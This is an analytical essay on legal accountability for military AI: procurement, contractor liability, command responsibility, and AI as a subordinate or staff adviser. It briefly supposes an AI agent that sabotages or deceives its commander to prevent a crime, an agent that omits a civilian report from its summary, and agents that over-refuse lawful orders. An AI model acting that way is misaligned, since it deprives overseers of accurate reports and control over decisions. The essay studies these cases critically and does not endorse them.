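Where no lawyer reviews the software, the army controls it mainly through the purchase. The contract usually specifies what the software must do, on what data, how fast and how accurately. The buyer then runs acceptance tests to check that the product meets these requirements. Other clauses can settle who may change the software later, who must approve updates, who may see the test data, and which uses the supplier permits.

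A buyer who can withhold payment has more leverage over a supplier than a legal adviser does. But acceptance tests establish only whether the army got what it ordered. Suppose the specification for the captain's agent required it to find the areas with the most enemy supply traffic. An agent that proposed the busiest road would pass, however many civilians drove on it, unless the contract also covered civilian traffic. A lawyer reviewing the agent under Article 36 would have had to raise the issue of civilian traffic.

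The result also depends on where the buyer tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse on images of Germany or Russia. The group wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard "model card" that lists the assessments, the training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. Procurement officers would then have some of the information a weapons reviewer needs.

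According to Goussac and Liivoja, suppliers may currently hold much of the performance data on military AI, and contract terms and proprietary claims can keep it from the state. They also observe that armed forces buy some AI more like a service than a good, because it needs repeated changes to stay safe and effective. In a University of Amsterdam interview, Klonowska describes engineers who work alongside commanders and constantly update the data, models and interface. She calls this "tinkering", considers it necessary, and warns that updated systems "usually cannot be adequately tested". Her doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners. If she is right, an acceptance test at delivery covers only the first of many versions.

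### The government contractor defence

In American law, the specification also affects who pays when equipment injures someone. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, claiming in part that the escape hatch opened outwards, so that water pressure held it shut.

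In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

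The Court reasoned from the government's own immunity. Federal law allows many lawsuits against the United States but excludes claims over discretionary policy choices. The Court considered the design of military equipment such a choice because it trades safety against combat performance. If juries made manufacturers pay damages for designs the government had chosen, the manufacturers would raise their prices and the government would bear the cost.

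When the defence succeeds, the manufacturer pays nothing. Soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries suffered in service, so they or their families bear the loss, apart from any government benefits. Foreign civilians are in a worse position, because the same federal statute excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime.

The defence would fit an image classifier that the army ordered to a detailed design, but it fits a general-purpose model badly. The government did not choose how the developer trained the model, and "assist with planning" is too vague to be a reasonably precise specification. The third condition also has a gap, because it covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. A supplier that never looked for a failure has nothing to disclose, and the defence gives it little reason to look harder than the contract requires.

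The Supreme Court has since read *Boyle* narrowly in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The case arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan that killed five people and wounded 17. The bomber was a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor. Winston Hencely, a wounded soldier, sued Fluor, and a lower court held that federal law blocked the suit. The Supreme Court rejected that holding by six votes to three. The law firm Bracewell (2026) explains that state law can apply where the government neither required nor authorised what the contractor did. Faegre Drinker, another firm, reads the opinion as limiting *Boyle* to cases where the government directed the contractor to do the very thing at issue.

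*Hencely* did not concern a design defect, so its effect on software suppliers is uncertain. Still, a developer whose update changed a targeting program without the army's approval would find it hard to argue that the government had directed the change.

### No fixed function to certify

Testers can certify a radar because they know what it is for. They measure the range at which it detects an aircraft of a given size and how often it reports an aircraft that isn't there. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks to test. Civilian programmers, for example, use Claude to write code. American forces also used it within the Maven Smart System, a military AI platform, during the war with Iran, according to press reports cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

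Certifying applications instead of the model is sensible, because testers can measure how well a model sorts maintenance reports without knowing everything else it can do, but somebody has to notice when a new application begins. With older equipment, a new use often meant new hardware or a new program, which officials could check when they bought it. A lieutenant whose unit has a language model for planning its own deliveries can ask it to find the enemy's deliveries without anyone buying anything or changing the software. The intended use, which is Klonowska's fourth test, was logistics when the army bought the model. The army can use access controls and logs to stop or detect such requests, but it is then relying on control of the users rather than on a certificate for the model.

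An update changes the model while its use stays the same, and it may affect every application at once. Suppose an army runs 40 applications on one model, and each update has a 2% chance of making any given application unacceptably worse. If those chances were independent, the probability that an update would do this to at least one application would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Testing every application 300 times after each update would take 12,000 trials. These numbers are illustrative, and in practice the chances would not be independent, because the applications share a model and one bad update could make many of them worse together.

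Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as changing software that defends a state's own networks so that it attacks an enemy's. As with the retrained drone, it is hard to tell whether a model update is material without testing it, and here the tests would have to cover every application.

### The comparison with operating systems

Operating systems share both features and are still considered equipment. The same system can run on payroll computers and radar consoles, and one patch can change every computer that installs it. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Administrators manage this risk by trying updates on a few machines first, keeping critical systems on an older version, and reverting if something breaks. An army could write the right to do the same into its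 contract with a model's developer.

Military software has also long been modified in the field. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who wrote in the 1980s that programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to modify software. He thought military software became reliable only through such changes.

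So neither feature by itself takes AI out of the class of equipment. The comparison is weaker because AI failures can be harder to notice. Operating systems carry out documented commands, so a tester can check whether a file was saved correctly, and the computers that crashed in 2024 visibly stopped working. A planning agent that has started to underestimate civilian traffic still produces a fluent plan. Klonowska says in the University of Amsterdam interview that, especially in war, it takes time to find out whether a targeting system is making mistakes. If the same model orders the wrong gearbox, a mechanic will notice when it arrives, but the captain might not learn that the search area was bad until after the strike.

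## The view that military AI is a subordinate soldier

People who see military AI as a subordinate would extend to machines the arrangement armies use to control soldiers. A captain who sends a patrol over a hill cannot inspect the soldiers' minds before they leave, may be unable to reach them by radio, and may learn of a mistake only after the shooting. Armies accept this uncertainty because they can manage it by training soldiers, giving them orders, supervising them and punishing misconduct, and by holding commanders to account for doing so properly.

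### Relying on judgement that nobody can fully predict

Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, describes soldiers as autonomous weapon systems, because they have to reason for themselves in combat and no training covers everything they will meet. Some fail terribly, and Corn gives the example of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who murdered 16 Afghan civilians in 2012. Yet nobody thinks it unlawful to send soldiers into combat. In Corn's account, the law allows this risk because soldiers act under responsible command, which obliges commanders to train, direct and discipline their forces so that they fight within the law.

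The US Army's doctrine of mission command encourages soldiers to use their own judgement. A commander states the purpose of an operation and the key tasks, and subordinates work out how to achieve them. The captain in the invented case treats his planning agent in much the same way when he tells it to stop the enemy's supply trucks and leaves the method open. Nobody gives a shell or a radar an order like that, which is a good reason to think the agent is more like a subordinate than they are.

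A commander who delegates a task remains responsible for it. Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the US Navy will relieve a captain of command if her crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that acts properly without her. Filler applies the same principle to officers who delegate to machines.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) make the detailed legal case for the comparison in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, which is about malicious software that finds and attacks targets in enemy networks. A commander who launches such a weapon to kill civilians is guilty as a perpetrator. But if the weapon chooses its own targets in a changing environment, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that the commander intended or knew of the crime. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore turn to command responsibility,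 which punishes a superior's failure to act.

Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander's relationship with an autonomous cyber weapon "resembles and replicates" the one with soldiers. Both soldiers and the weapon operate within a system of command and control, made up of the people, procedures, equipment and legal authority through which a commander plans, directs, monitors and corrects operations. Soldiers make their own decisions but remain subordinates because this system limits their independence, and they think the same is true of the weapon. The main difference they see is that a commander controls soldiers through personal and institutional means and the weapon through technical ones.

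Peter Margulies, an American law professor, reached a similar view in a 2017 book chapter. He called for "dynamic diligence", under which specially trained commanders would keep supervising an autonomous weapon, periodically assess its performance, and adjust the limits on its range, its operating time and the civilian harm it may cause. This supervision would continue throughout the weapon's use, as it does with soldiers, whereas a weapons review takes place mostly beforehand.

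Another American law professor, Jens David Ohlin, argues in his 2016 article *The Combatant's Stance* that soldiers who face a sufficiently sophisticated enemy machine have to attribute aims and beliefs to it to make sense of what it does, as they would with a human opponent. For example, a soldier who sees drones circling a bridge may reason that they are waiting for the relief column, and this may predict their movements better than anything he knows about their software.

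Ohlin's argument explains why the comparison comes naturally to people in combat. It is weaker as an argument about legal status, because chess players also ask what a program is trying to do without concluding that it has duties. Ohlin also argues that commanders can be guilty of committing war crimes through such a machine, whatever its moral status.

### Effective control

Command responsibility took its modern form after the Second World War, when an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities by his troops, and the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand. Additional Protocol I includes the doctrine, as do the statutes of the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. For military commanders, Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires a prosecutor to prove that:

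- The accused had effective control over the forces in question.
- Those forces committed crimes or were about to.
- The accused knew this or should have known it.
- The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit the matter to the authorities.

The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, though judges disagree about what this adds.

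The court explained effective control in its 2016 judgment against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic. It means the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. (Appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, largely because of errors in how the trial judges had assessed the measures he took.) The trial judges listed ten factors that may indicate effective control:

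- the commander's official position and actual tasks
- the power to give orders, including orders to fight
- the ability to make sure that the forces follow orders
- the ability to move units under a different command or change the command structure
- the power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members of the forces, and to start investigations
- the authority to send forces into the fighting and withdraw them
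- independent access to weapons, communications and other means of waging war
- control over finances
- the ability to represent the forces in negotiations or with outsiders
- a public profile as a representative of the movement's ideology

Buchan and Tsagourias find that most of these factors apply to autonomous cyber weapons. A commander can give such a weapon orders, change its instructions, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it. The captain can do several of these things with his drones, at least until they take off.

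Spadaro replies that commanders take such decisions about every weapon in the arsenal. The captain also decides where a mortar goes, replaces it when it wears out and withdraws it when the enemy gets close, but the mortar is not considered a subordinate. The other factors, such as ideology, negotiations, promotion and discipline, make sense only for people. The treaties also support this view. Article 87 of the Protocol covers members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control", and scholars generally understand the superior-subordinate relationship as one between two individuals.

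Her objection is convincing. The judges drew up the list to find out which people Bemba controlled, so the fact that a machine meets some of the factors does not show that the doctrine covers machines. The argument from the command system has a similar weakness. Fuel trucks and radios also belong to that system, and a commander plans, monitors and corrects their use. An AI agent differs from them because it can choose between courses of action, and Buchan and Tsagourias would need to show why that ability makes it a subordinate in law.

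Military dogs have some of this capacity, but the law still does not treat them as subordinates. Warren and Hillas's *When Robots Go To War* notes that American law classes military working dogs as equipment, although they are alive, conscious and trained. Each handler is personally responsible for what the dog does. At Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, Sergeant Michael Smith had his dog bite a detainee, and a court-martial convicted him of this and other offences. The court did not have to decide whether the dog had committed a crime. The case was easier than the case of the captain's drones, because Smith was present and directed the dog.

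Even if a machine could be a subordinate, a commander might not control it effectively. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that he may lose control of the weapon if it acts too fast, sends back more data than he can absorb, or enters a network where he cannot reach it. They mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz facility, which had no internet connection. The worm's operators therefore could not communicate with it after its release.

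This limits the doctrine's usefulness. It applies most easily to machines that a commander supervises closely, but a commander who watches a drone approach a civilian car and deliberately lets it strike may be directly guilty anyway. It is least likely to apply to highly autonomous weapons, where Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that it faces serious challenges, even though these weapons led them to look beyond direct guilt.

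They also allow for a second commander in very exceptional cases. A programmer outside the chain of command could share responsibility if he decides how the weapon will behave and the officer relies on his work without question. This would not extend to manufacturers or most developers.

### What the commander should have known

If a commander's weapon sends a report that it is about to attack a civilian network, and he has time to read it, he knows the attack is coming. If the weapon attacks nanoseconds after sending the report, he probably does not. Most of the difficult cases would therefore depend on what he should have known.

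The UN tribunals required that the commander had some information that put him on notice. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard goes further, and judges at the International Criminal Court have read it as a duty to find out what one's forces are doing. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that an officer cannot plead ignorance of technology, but has to learn what his weapons can and cannot do and question the information they give him. If the army offers him an update that distinguishes civilian targets better and he does not install it, a court could find that he should have expected the old version's mistakes.

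Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) objects that the "should have known" standard assumes a level of understanding and foresight that commanders often lack. If an officer neither controls nor understands the system, it means little to say that he should have known what it would do.

Buchan and Tsagourias have a partial answer. They accept that nobody can foresee every way an adaptive weapon will respond, but they say that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon that he has not tested or whose behaviour he cannot reliably predict. The officer's fault then lies in the decision to launch. This is a good answer, but someone who holds the weapon view can give the same one without treating the drone as a subordinate.

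Spadaro argues that an initial malfunction may not be a war crime by anyone, since the operator may not have foreseen it. After that, both the operator and the superior are on notice that it could happen again. If the captain learned in May that the recognition software mistakes bakery vans for army trucks, he could not claim to be surprised by the same error in June, and his own superior might have to ground the drones until someone fixed the fault.

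### Preventing and punishing

Courts expect commanders to prevent crimes by training their forces in the law, obtaining reports on operations, giving suitable orders, and removing violent subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias find technical counterparts for much of this. A commander can make sure the weapon has been tested and protected against tampering, limit where and how long it operates, give it a list of protected targets, and supervise it in real time where possible. If a design flaw leads to an unlawful attack, the commander must have it corrected or take the weapon out of use.

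They would also bind the commander's successor. Courts have generally refused to hold commanders responsible for crimes that their forces committed before the commanders took over. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a new commander who learns of an earlier unlawful attack by the weapon must have it reassessed, reprogrammed or withdrawn. This would be a sensible rule for software in any case, because a fault in the software remains after the commander changes.

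The duty to punish is harder to adapt. The UN tribunals' statutes refer to punishing the perpetrators, while the Rome Statute refers to repressing crimes, which the Bemba judges took to include restraining and holding back. An officer can restrain a drone by switching it off. But the Rome Statute also refers to submitting the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution, and a drone cannot be prosecuted. Spadaro points out that effective control means the ability to carry out these duties. She argues that a superior who can never discipline the machine or send it to court does not have effective control over it in the legal sense.

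Trying a robot would require changing more than the Rome Statute. According to Warren and Hillas, an American court-martial could try one only if Congress amended the military's criminal code or the president ordered a new interpretation of it. Even then, a sentence would achieve little, because the threat of prison cannot deter software that has no concern for its own future.

Soldiers obey partly because of punishment, but Corn stresses leadership, which takes longer. Commanders keep training soldiers after they join the unit and build a culture that supports both aggression towards the enemy and restraint towards civilians. A commander cannot do this with an autonomous weapon. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier sent straight from basic training into combat, and adds that even this soldier would start to absorb the unit's culture on his first day. Although Corn begins by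 calling soldiers autonomous weapon systems, he concludes that command does not affect machines in the same way.

He therefore wants the law to hold the officials who buy and field such weapons criminally responsible for foreseeable failures, much as it now holds field commanders responsible for their troops' foreseeable crimes. He would also require more confidence in the machine than in a soldier, partly because experts should be able to find faults in software that they could never find in a human mind. This expectation was optimistic even in 2016, because inspection does not reveal every fault in a trained model.

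Corn's claim that field commanders cannot shape the machine's judgement also needs some qualification now. The captain can tell a planning agent built on a language model to avoid roads near villages, and he can correct its first proposal. This gives him more influence over the agent than an officer has over a missile he fires. But he cannot be sure that the agent will apply his correction to a new situation, and the developer may replace the model next month.

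### Whether anyone has committed a crime

A superior can be held liable under command responsibility only if there has been a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways to establish one when a machine has attacked civilians. The first is to attribute the necessary mental state to the weapon. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events, and they argue that a weapon can be aware of what it senses and of the effects its programming predicts.

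This argument uses "awareness" in two senses. A drone's software may be aware in the sense that it registers a vehicle and calculates that a warhead will destroy it. In criminal law, courts consider awareness to decide whether someone deserves blame, and Spadaro objects that blame applies only to humans.

Buchan and Tsagourias prefer their second argument, which does without the mental element. They say that for this purpose a crime is simply the prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians. If a soldier with a severe mental illness kills civilians, he may have an excuse, but a commander who could have stopped him and did not is still responsible. They conclude that a commander can be responsible for a machine that is never to blame. (Others compare such machines with child soldiers for similar reasons.)

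Spadaro answers that excuses cover exceptional people and situations, whereas no machine can form the required intent. In her view, superior responsibility requires that the subordinate commit, or be about to commit, a crime with all its elements. This requirement also restricts cases against the superior of a drone's human operator. If the drone's autonomy prevents the operator from having the required intent or knowledge, the operator commits no crime for which the superior could be responsible.

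The invented case shows how far the second argument would extend the law. If a human scout, rather than software, had honestly mistaken the civilian vehicle for a supply truck and fired on it, he would probably have committed no war crime, because he would not have intended to attack civilians. The captain would therefore not be liable for failing to prevent one. If the prohibited act alone were enough, the captain might be criminally liable for the scout's mistake as well as the drone's, if the captain should have foreseen it.

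This dispute stems from an older one about what the commander is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias follow a Yugoslavia tribunal judgment that treats command responsibility as neglect of the commander's own duty, so it matters less whether the subordinate was to blame. Spadaro cites a commentary on the Rome Statute according to which most scholars and judges hold the commander responsible for the subordinate's crime itself. That view requires someone to have committed a crime.

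### What the doctrine can still do

Spadaro still applies command responsibility among the people who use the machines, so the captain answers for his crew, and his colonel answers for him. She also uses the doctrine as a guide to what supervision should involve. Superiors should make sure that operators understand how a system works, how it may malfunction and how to switch it off. They should decide how much automation a mission calls for, set limits on area and time, and require reports after attacks. They also need to understand the technology well enough to judge whether their subordinates are using it lawfully.

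Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, also uses the doctrine as a model, to define meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much human understanding and intervention the use of force requires. Commanders would inform their forces about the system, limit where and for how long it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. Margulies recommends similar measures, as do Buchan and Tsagourias. An army could adopt nearly all of these measures without deciding whether a drone is a subordinate.

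The two sides therefore disagree mainly about criminal liability. Under current law, Spadaro has the better case. The treaties refer to persons and forces, courts have applied the doctrine only to human subordinates, and Buchan and Tsagourias themselves say the doctrine would need adjustments and "interpretative refinement". A court that accepted their reading would be extending a criminal offence by analogy, which Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids.

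States could change the law by amending the Rome Statute, concluding a new treaty, or gradually changing their military codes and practice. Spadaro doubts this is necessary or useful. She fears a rule under which whoever was nominally in charge of a machine would be convicted of a crime nobody intended, even if that person was at most careless. Crootof likewise considers it unjust to punish commanders for the acts of a machine they could neither predict nor punish.

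This objection is weaker against a narrower reform. A state could make it an offence to supervise an autonomous weapon with gross negligence, define the required checks, and set penalties well below those for war crimes. The prosecutor would have to prove the officer's own fault, but not that the machine was guilty of anything. Such a law would achieve much of what Buchan and Tsagourias want, since they too see the wrong as the commander's neglect of duty. Courts would also not need to compare the weapon to a soldier.

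More rules of this kind would demand a lot of officers. In a paper on moral responsibility for autonomous weapons, Schieman expects that people will still share responsibility, as they long have in war, but will need more foresight and competence because of new technology. An army that adopted such an offence would have to give its captains the time and test data to meet the standard.

### Disobedience and unlawful orders

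Soldiers sometimes disobey, and widespread disobedience can show that a commander lacks effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias think a machine that acts in a way the commander did not expect is still carrying out the order, not disobeying it. It has processed the information differently, so the commander may remain responsible. They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon that pursues its own goal outside the framework of command. The commander does not effectively control such a weapon and is not liable for it under this doctrine.

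This distinction would be difficult to apply. If the captain's planning agent proposed a busy road, it might have misread his order or been pursuing an aim that its training had accidentally produced. The proposal would look the same in both cases, yet on their account the captain's liability could depend on which it was. He would also have an incentive to blame every serious failure on a rogue system.

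However, the law sometimes requires soldiers to disobey orders. Under the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders has a defence only if he was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is a standard example of a manifestly unlawful order. Soldiers who refuse such orders are one of the last protections victims have, and an army that replaces them with obedient machines removes that protection.

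In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that designers should build a similar protection into AI, so that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, refuse to take illegal actions for their users. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They would place legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons with rights. This departs from Sassòli's view that only humans have duties under the law of war.

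The proposal is strongest when the crime is evident from the order itself. If an officer told a planning agent to find the best time to bomb a working hospital in order to kill the patients, the agent could refuse without subtle legal reasoning. If agents refused such orders, a government that wanted to commit atrocities would have to find people willing to plan them or remove the safeguard, which might require the help of many engineers.

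But many unlawful attacks do not begin with an unlawful order. The captain's order to stop supply trucks was lawful, and the three people died because the software misidentified their vehicle. A drone that refused every order to attack civilians would still have attacked them, because it had classified them as something else. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the agent may not know how important the target is or what other units are doing.

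Mistaken refusals could also outnumber correct ones if unlawful orders were rare. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and refuses 95% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 209 orders, and about 200 of those refusals would be mistakes. Officers would soon learn to override it. If designers limited refusals to manifestly unlawful orders, the agent might refuse only six of the ten unlawful orders, but also only about ten lawful ones (0.1%). Officers would have much better reason to take those 16 refusals seriously. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests why the "manifestly unlawful" standard may suit machines as well as soldiers.

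An enemy could exploit an agent's refusal to attack medical vehicles by painting red crosses on its own ammunition trucks. Armed forces will also ask who decides what the agent refuses. If the supplier decides, a company can block an operation that the government's lawyers have approved, but if the army decides, a government that intends to break the law can change what the agent refuses.

Filler criticises a broader claim, that machines could be morally superior to soldiers because they would refuse prohibited acts regardless of fear or anger. He replies that consistency does not make a machine moral, since it can follow its rules perfectly in a situation they were not written for, and it cannot recognise mercy. This is a sound objection to letting machines make moral decisions, but it is not a reason to build machines that will carry out a massacre. Filler's other worry, that officers will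 use AI to shield themselves from responsibility, applies more directly, because an officer might take the machine's compliance as proof that his order was lawful.

Refusing an order also does not necessarily make the machine a subordinate. Engineers could see the refusal as a safety feature, like a mechanism that stops an aircraft's guns from firing while it is on the ground. A system that stops and reports the problem leaves the decision with people, but it would take that decision from them if it sabotaged the operation or deceived its commander to prevent a crime. Its report would also affect the commander's liability. If the agent warned the captain that a target appeared to be a clinic, and he overrode the warning without checking, he would find it hard to convince a court that he could not have known.

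## The view that military AI is a staff officer or adviser

The captain's planning agent only recommended a search area, and the captain decided. Armies already have staff officers who make such recommendations, so many officers compare this software to a member of the staff rather than to a soldier under command. Scale AI, an American company that sells planning software to the Pentagon, wrote that AI has so far performed at best like a clever junior staff member.

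### What a staff does

A general's staff reads intelligence reports, counts the ammunition and works out how long a column will take to cross a river, because the general cannot do all of this alone. American and NATO headquarters divide the staff into numbered sections, including J2 for intelligence, J3 for current operations, J4 for logistics and J5 for future plans.

When a mission arrives, the staff works out what it requires, gathers information and drafts a few alternative plans, known as courses of action. Officers work through each plan against the enemy's likely responses, compare the results and recommend one. The commander accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, and the staff turns the decision into written orders. Staff officers have no authority of their own over the fighting units and issue orders in the commander's name.

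Comparing military AI to a staff officer or adviser avoids much of the trouble with calling it a subordinate. Nobody has to show that software can be under command or commit a crime, because the commander makes the decision and is responsible for it. Major General John Cogbill, who commands the US 11th Airborne Division, took this view at a symposium in May. He said that AI is a great tool but cannot replace command responsibility or the acceptance of risk, according to DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026).

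### The case for AI on the staff

Benjamin Jensen, who directs a research group at CSIS and is a US Army reserve officer, argues in *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (American University, 2025) that headquarters have grown too large. He writes that Napoleon would recognise a modern staff. Armies have added people to handle air, space and information operations, and then more people to coordinate them. A big command post also gives off radio signals that an enemy can use to find it and hit it with missiles or drones. AI agents could take over routine work such as drafting plans and updating estimates, so a smaller team could do the job and the command post would be a smaller target.

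He expects the remaining officers to use the time they save to ask "what if" questions. They could change an assumption, have an agent play the enemy and see whether the plan still works. The argument may be even stronger for junior commanders. A captain usually has no staff, so his choice is often between an agent's analysis and very little analysis.

Jensen developed the idea with Matthew Strohmeyer of Scale AI in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report funded by the Pentagon's AI office. They compare three designs. One gives each existing staff section its own agent. In another, competing teams of agents produce plans for the commander to choose between. They prefer the third, the "Adaptive Staff", in which a small human team works with planning agents in a continuous loop and revises the plan as news arrives.

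The evidence for that preference is thin. Jensen and Strohmeyer used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to assess the three designs against Chinese campaigns such as a blockade of Taiwan, then discussed the results in three workshops of about ten experienced officers each. They call the results illustrative. Language models were in effect used to evaluate plans for expanding the use of language models, and no real headquarters tried any of the designs against an opponent.

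The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts a narrower version of the case. In a 2019 position paper on AI in armed conflict, it called such systems tools rather than advisers and wrote that they must serve human decision-makers and add to their abilities, not replace them. It thought that faster and wider analysis could help commanders obey the law and protect civilians, but that relying too heavily on it could make their decisions worse.

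Jensen and the Red Cross both leave the decision to a human, but they would use the saved time differently. If an agent cuts a day's planning to an hour, the commander can use the other hours to check the plan, or he can attack before the enemy is ready. Jensen wants some of each, and Jensen and Strohmeyer stress acting faster than China. More time checking the plan means a later attack, and an army that has also cut its staff will have fewer people to do the checking.

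### The American programmes in late 2026

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, does the most staff work connected with attacks. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen and marks possible targets. It also proposes an aircraft or other platform, and a munition, to use against each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. About 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell that worked during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

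Maven is also becoming an ordinary office system. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine command, and that Marines now file their situation reports through it. Officials told Terrill that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting. In Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets.

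Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, comes closest to the work of a planning staff. When the unit announced the project, it wanted software that would summarise information, draft operations plans and orders, and wargame and compare courses of action (DefenseScoop, 2025). Scale AI supplies the agents. The developers say the agents will always work under human oversight, according to The Maritime Executive, but this could mean that an officer checks the whole plan or only signs it at the end.

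The American commands for the Pacific and Europe were using it by October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The same item repeats a claim that planning teams with AI analysed a mission 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. The figure also appears in an advertisement for an e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. An independent organisation reportedly ran the test, but neither source names it or gives the number of teams, so the claim deserves little weight for now.

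GenAI.mil is a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. It began with Google's Gemini, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it added the two rivals in August. Staff can also build their own agents on it without writing code. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that they had made more than 100,000 by July. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the most popular agents write first drafts of after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation will need. The user is supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

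These agents started on unclassified networks, and Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) quotes a senior official on plans to extend them to classified and top secret ones. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. That figure comes from the officer who leads the team that built the agent.

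US Space Command has gone further and used AI to help prepare a campaign order. Oxford (2026) reports in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* that teams gave the software doctrine, manuals and the command's objectives, and that staff members then verified what it wrote. One of the organisers called the process "AI generated, human curated". The software did the drafting that a junior officer usually does for a senior one to correct, which left all the humans as editors.

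### When a commander may rely on advice

In the autumn of 1944 a German army under General Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway. Expecting Soviet troops to follow, Rendulic had the population removed and the houses destroyed so that the pursuers would find no shelter. The pursuit he feared never came. The judges in the Hostages Case saw, with hindsight, no military necessity for the destruction. They nevertheless acquitted him on this charge, because he could honestly have believed it necessary on the facts as they appeared to him at the time. (They convicted him of other crimes.)

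Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. Modern courts and military manuals require the belief to be reasonable as well as honest. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

The rule protects commanders who rely on their staff, and there is no obvious reason it should not also protect those who rely on software. If the captain relied on his agent's report that no civilians used the road, and had good grounds to trust it, he did not break the law merely because the report was wrong. His grounds would include the agent's record on similar tasks and the lack of any sign of a problem. It would not be enough for him to say that the computer recommended it, just as it would not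 be enough for a general to say that some lieutenant had told him so.

But suppose the agent had read a report of refugees on the road and left it out of its summary. The captain could have found that report in seconds by asking the agent whether any source mentioned civilians, whereas searching a paper archive might have taken him a day. More information was therefore reasonably available to him than to his predecessors, and a court could expect more of him. It could not expect him to read everything the agent had read, but it could expect him to ask that question, because he had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

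### When the staff officer is guilty

Staff officers can also commit crimes through the orders they write. In the High Command case, another of the Nuremberg trials, American judges tried senior German officers, including several who had held staff posts. One defendant, Rudolf Lehmann, headed the legal department of the armed forces' high command. He helped draft an order that let German troops shoot without trial Soviet civilians suspected of resistance, and that largely freed soldiers from prosecution for crimes against civilians. The judges convicted Lehmann even though the idea was Hitler's and he commanded no troops.

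They held that a staff officer commits a crime by putting a criminal idea into the form of an order, personally or through subordinates, or by making sure that such an order reaches the units that will carry it out. They did not hold staff officers guilty just because troops under the same headquarters committed crimes, since staff officers have no authority to command those troops.

An officer who tells an AI agent to write an order to kill prisoners, and passes that order on, can plainly be guilty, although the software cannot. The judges already covered officers who had others do the drafting, and it should make no difference that the drafter is now a program. The commander who signs the order is guilty too.

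Responsibility is harder to assign when no human had the criminal idea behind an order. An agent asked for a plan to cut a supply route might add a hospital's generator to a list of 200 targets because the hospital shares a power line with a depot. If a human planner had knowingly added the generator, and it was not a lawful target, he could be held responsible for it, as Lehmann was. If the agent added it and the officers approved the list without noticing, nobody on the staff knowingly put a criminal idea into an order. The officers may have been careless, but the tribunal in the High Command case did not hold staff officers criminally liable for carelessness.

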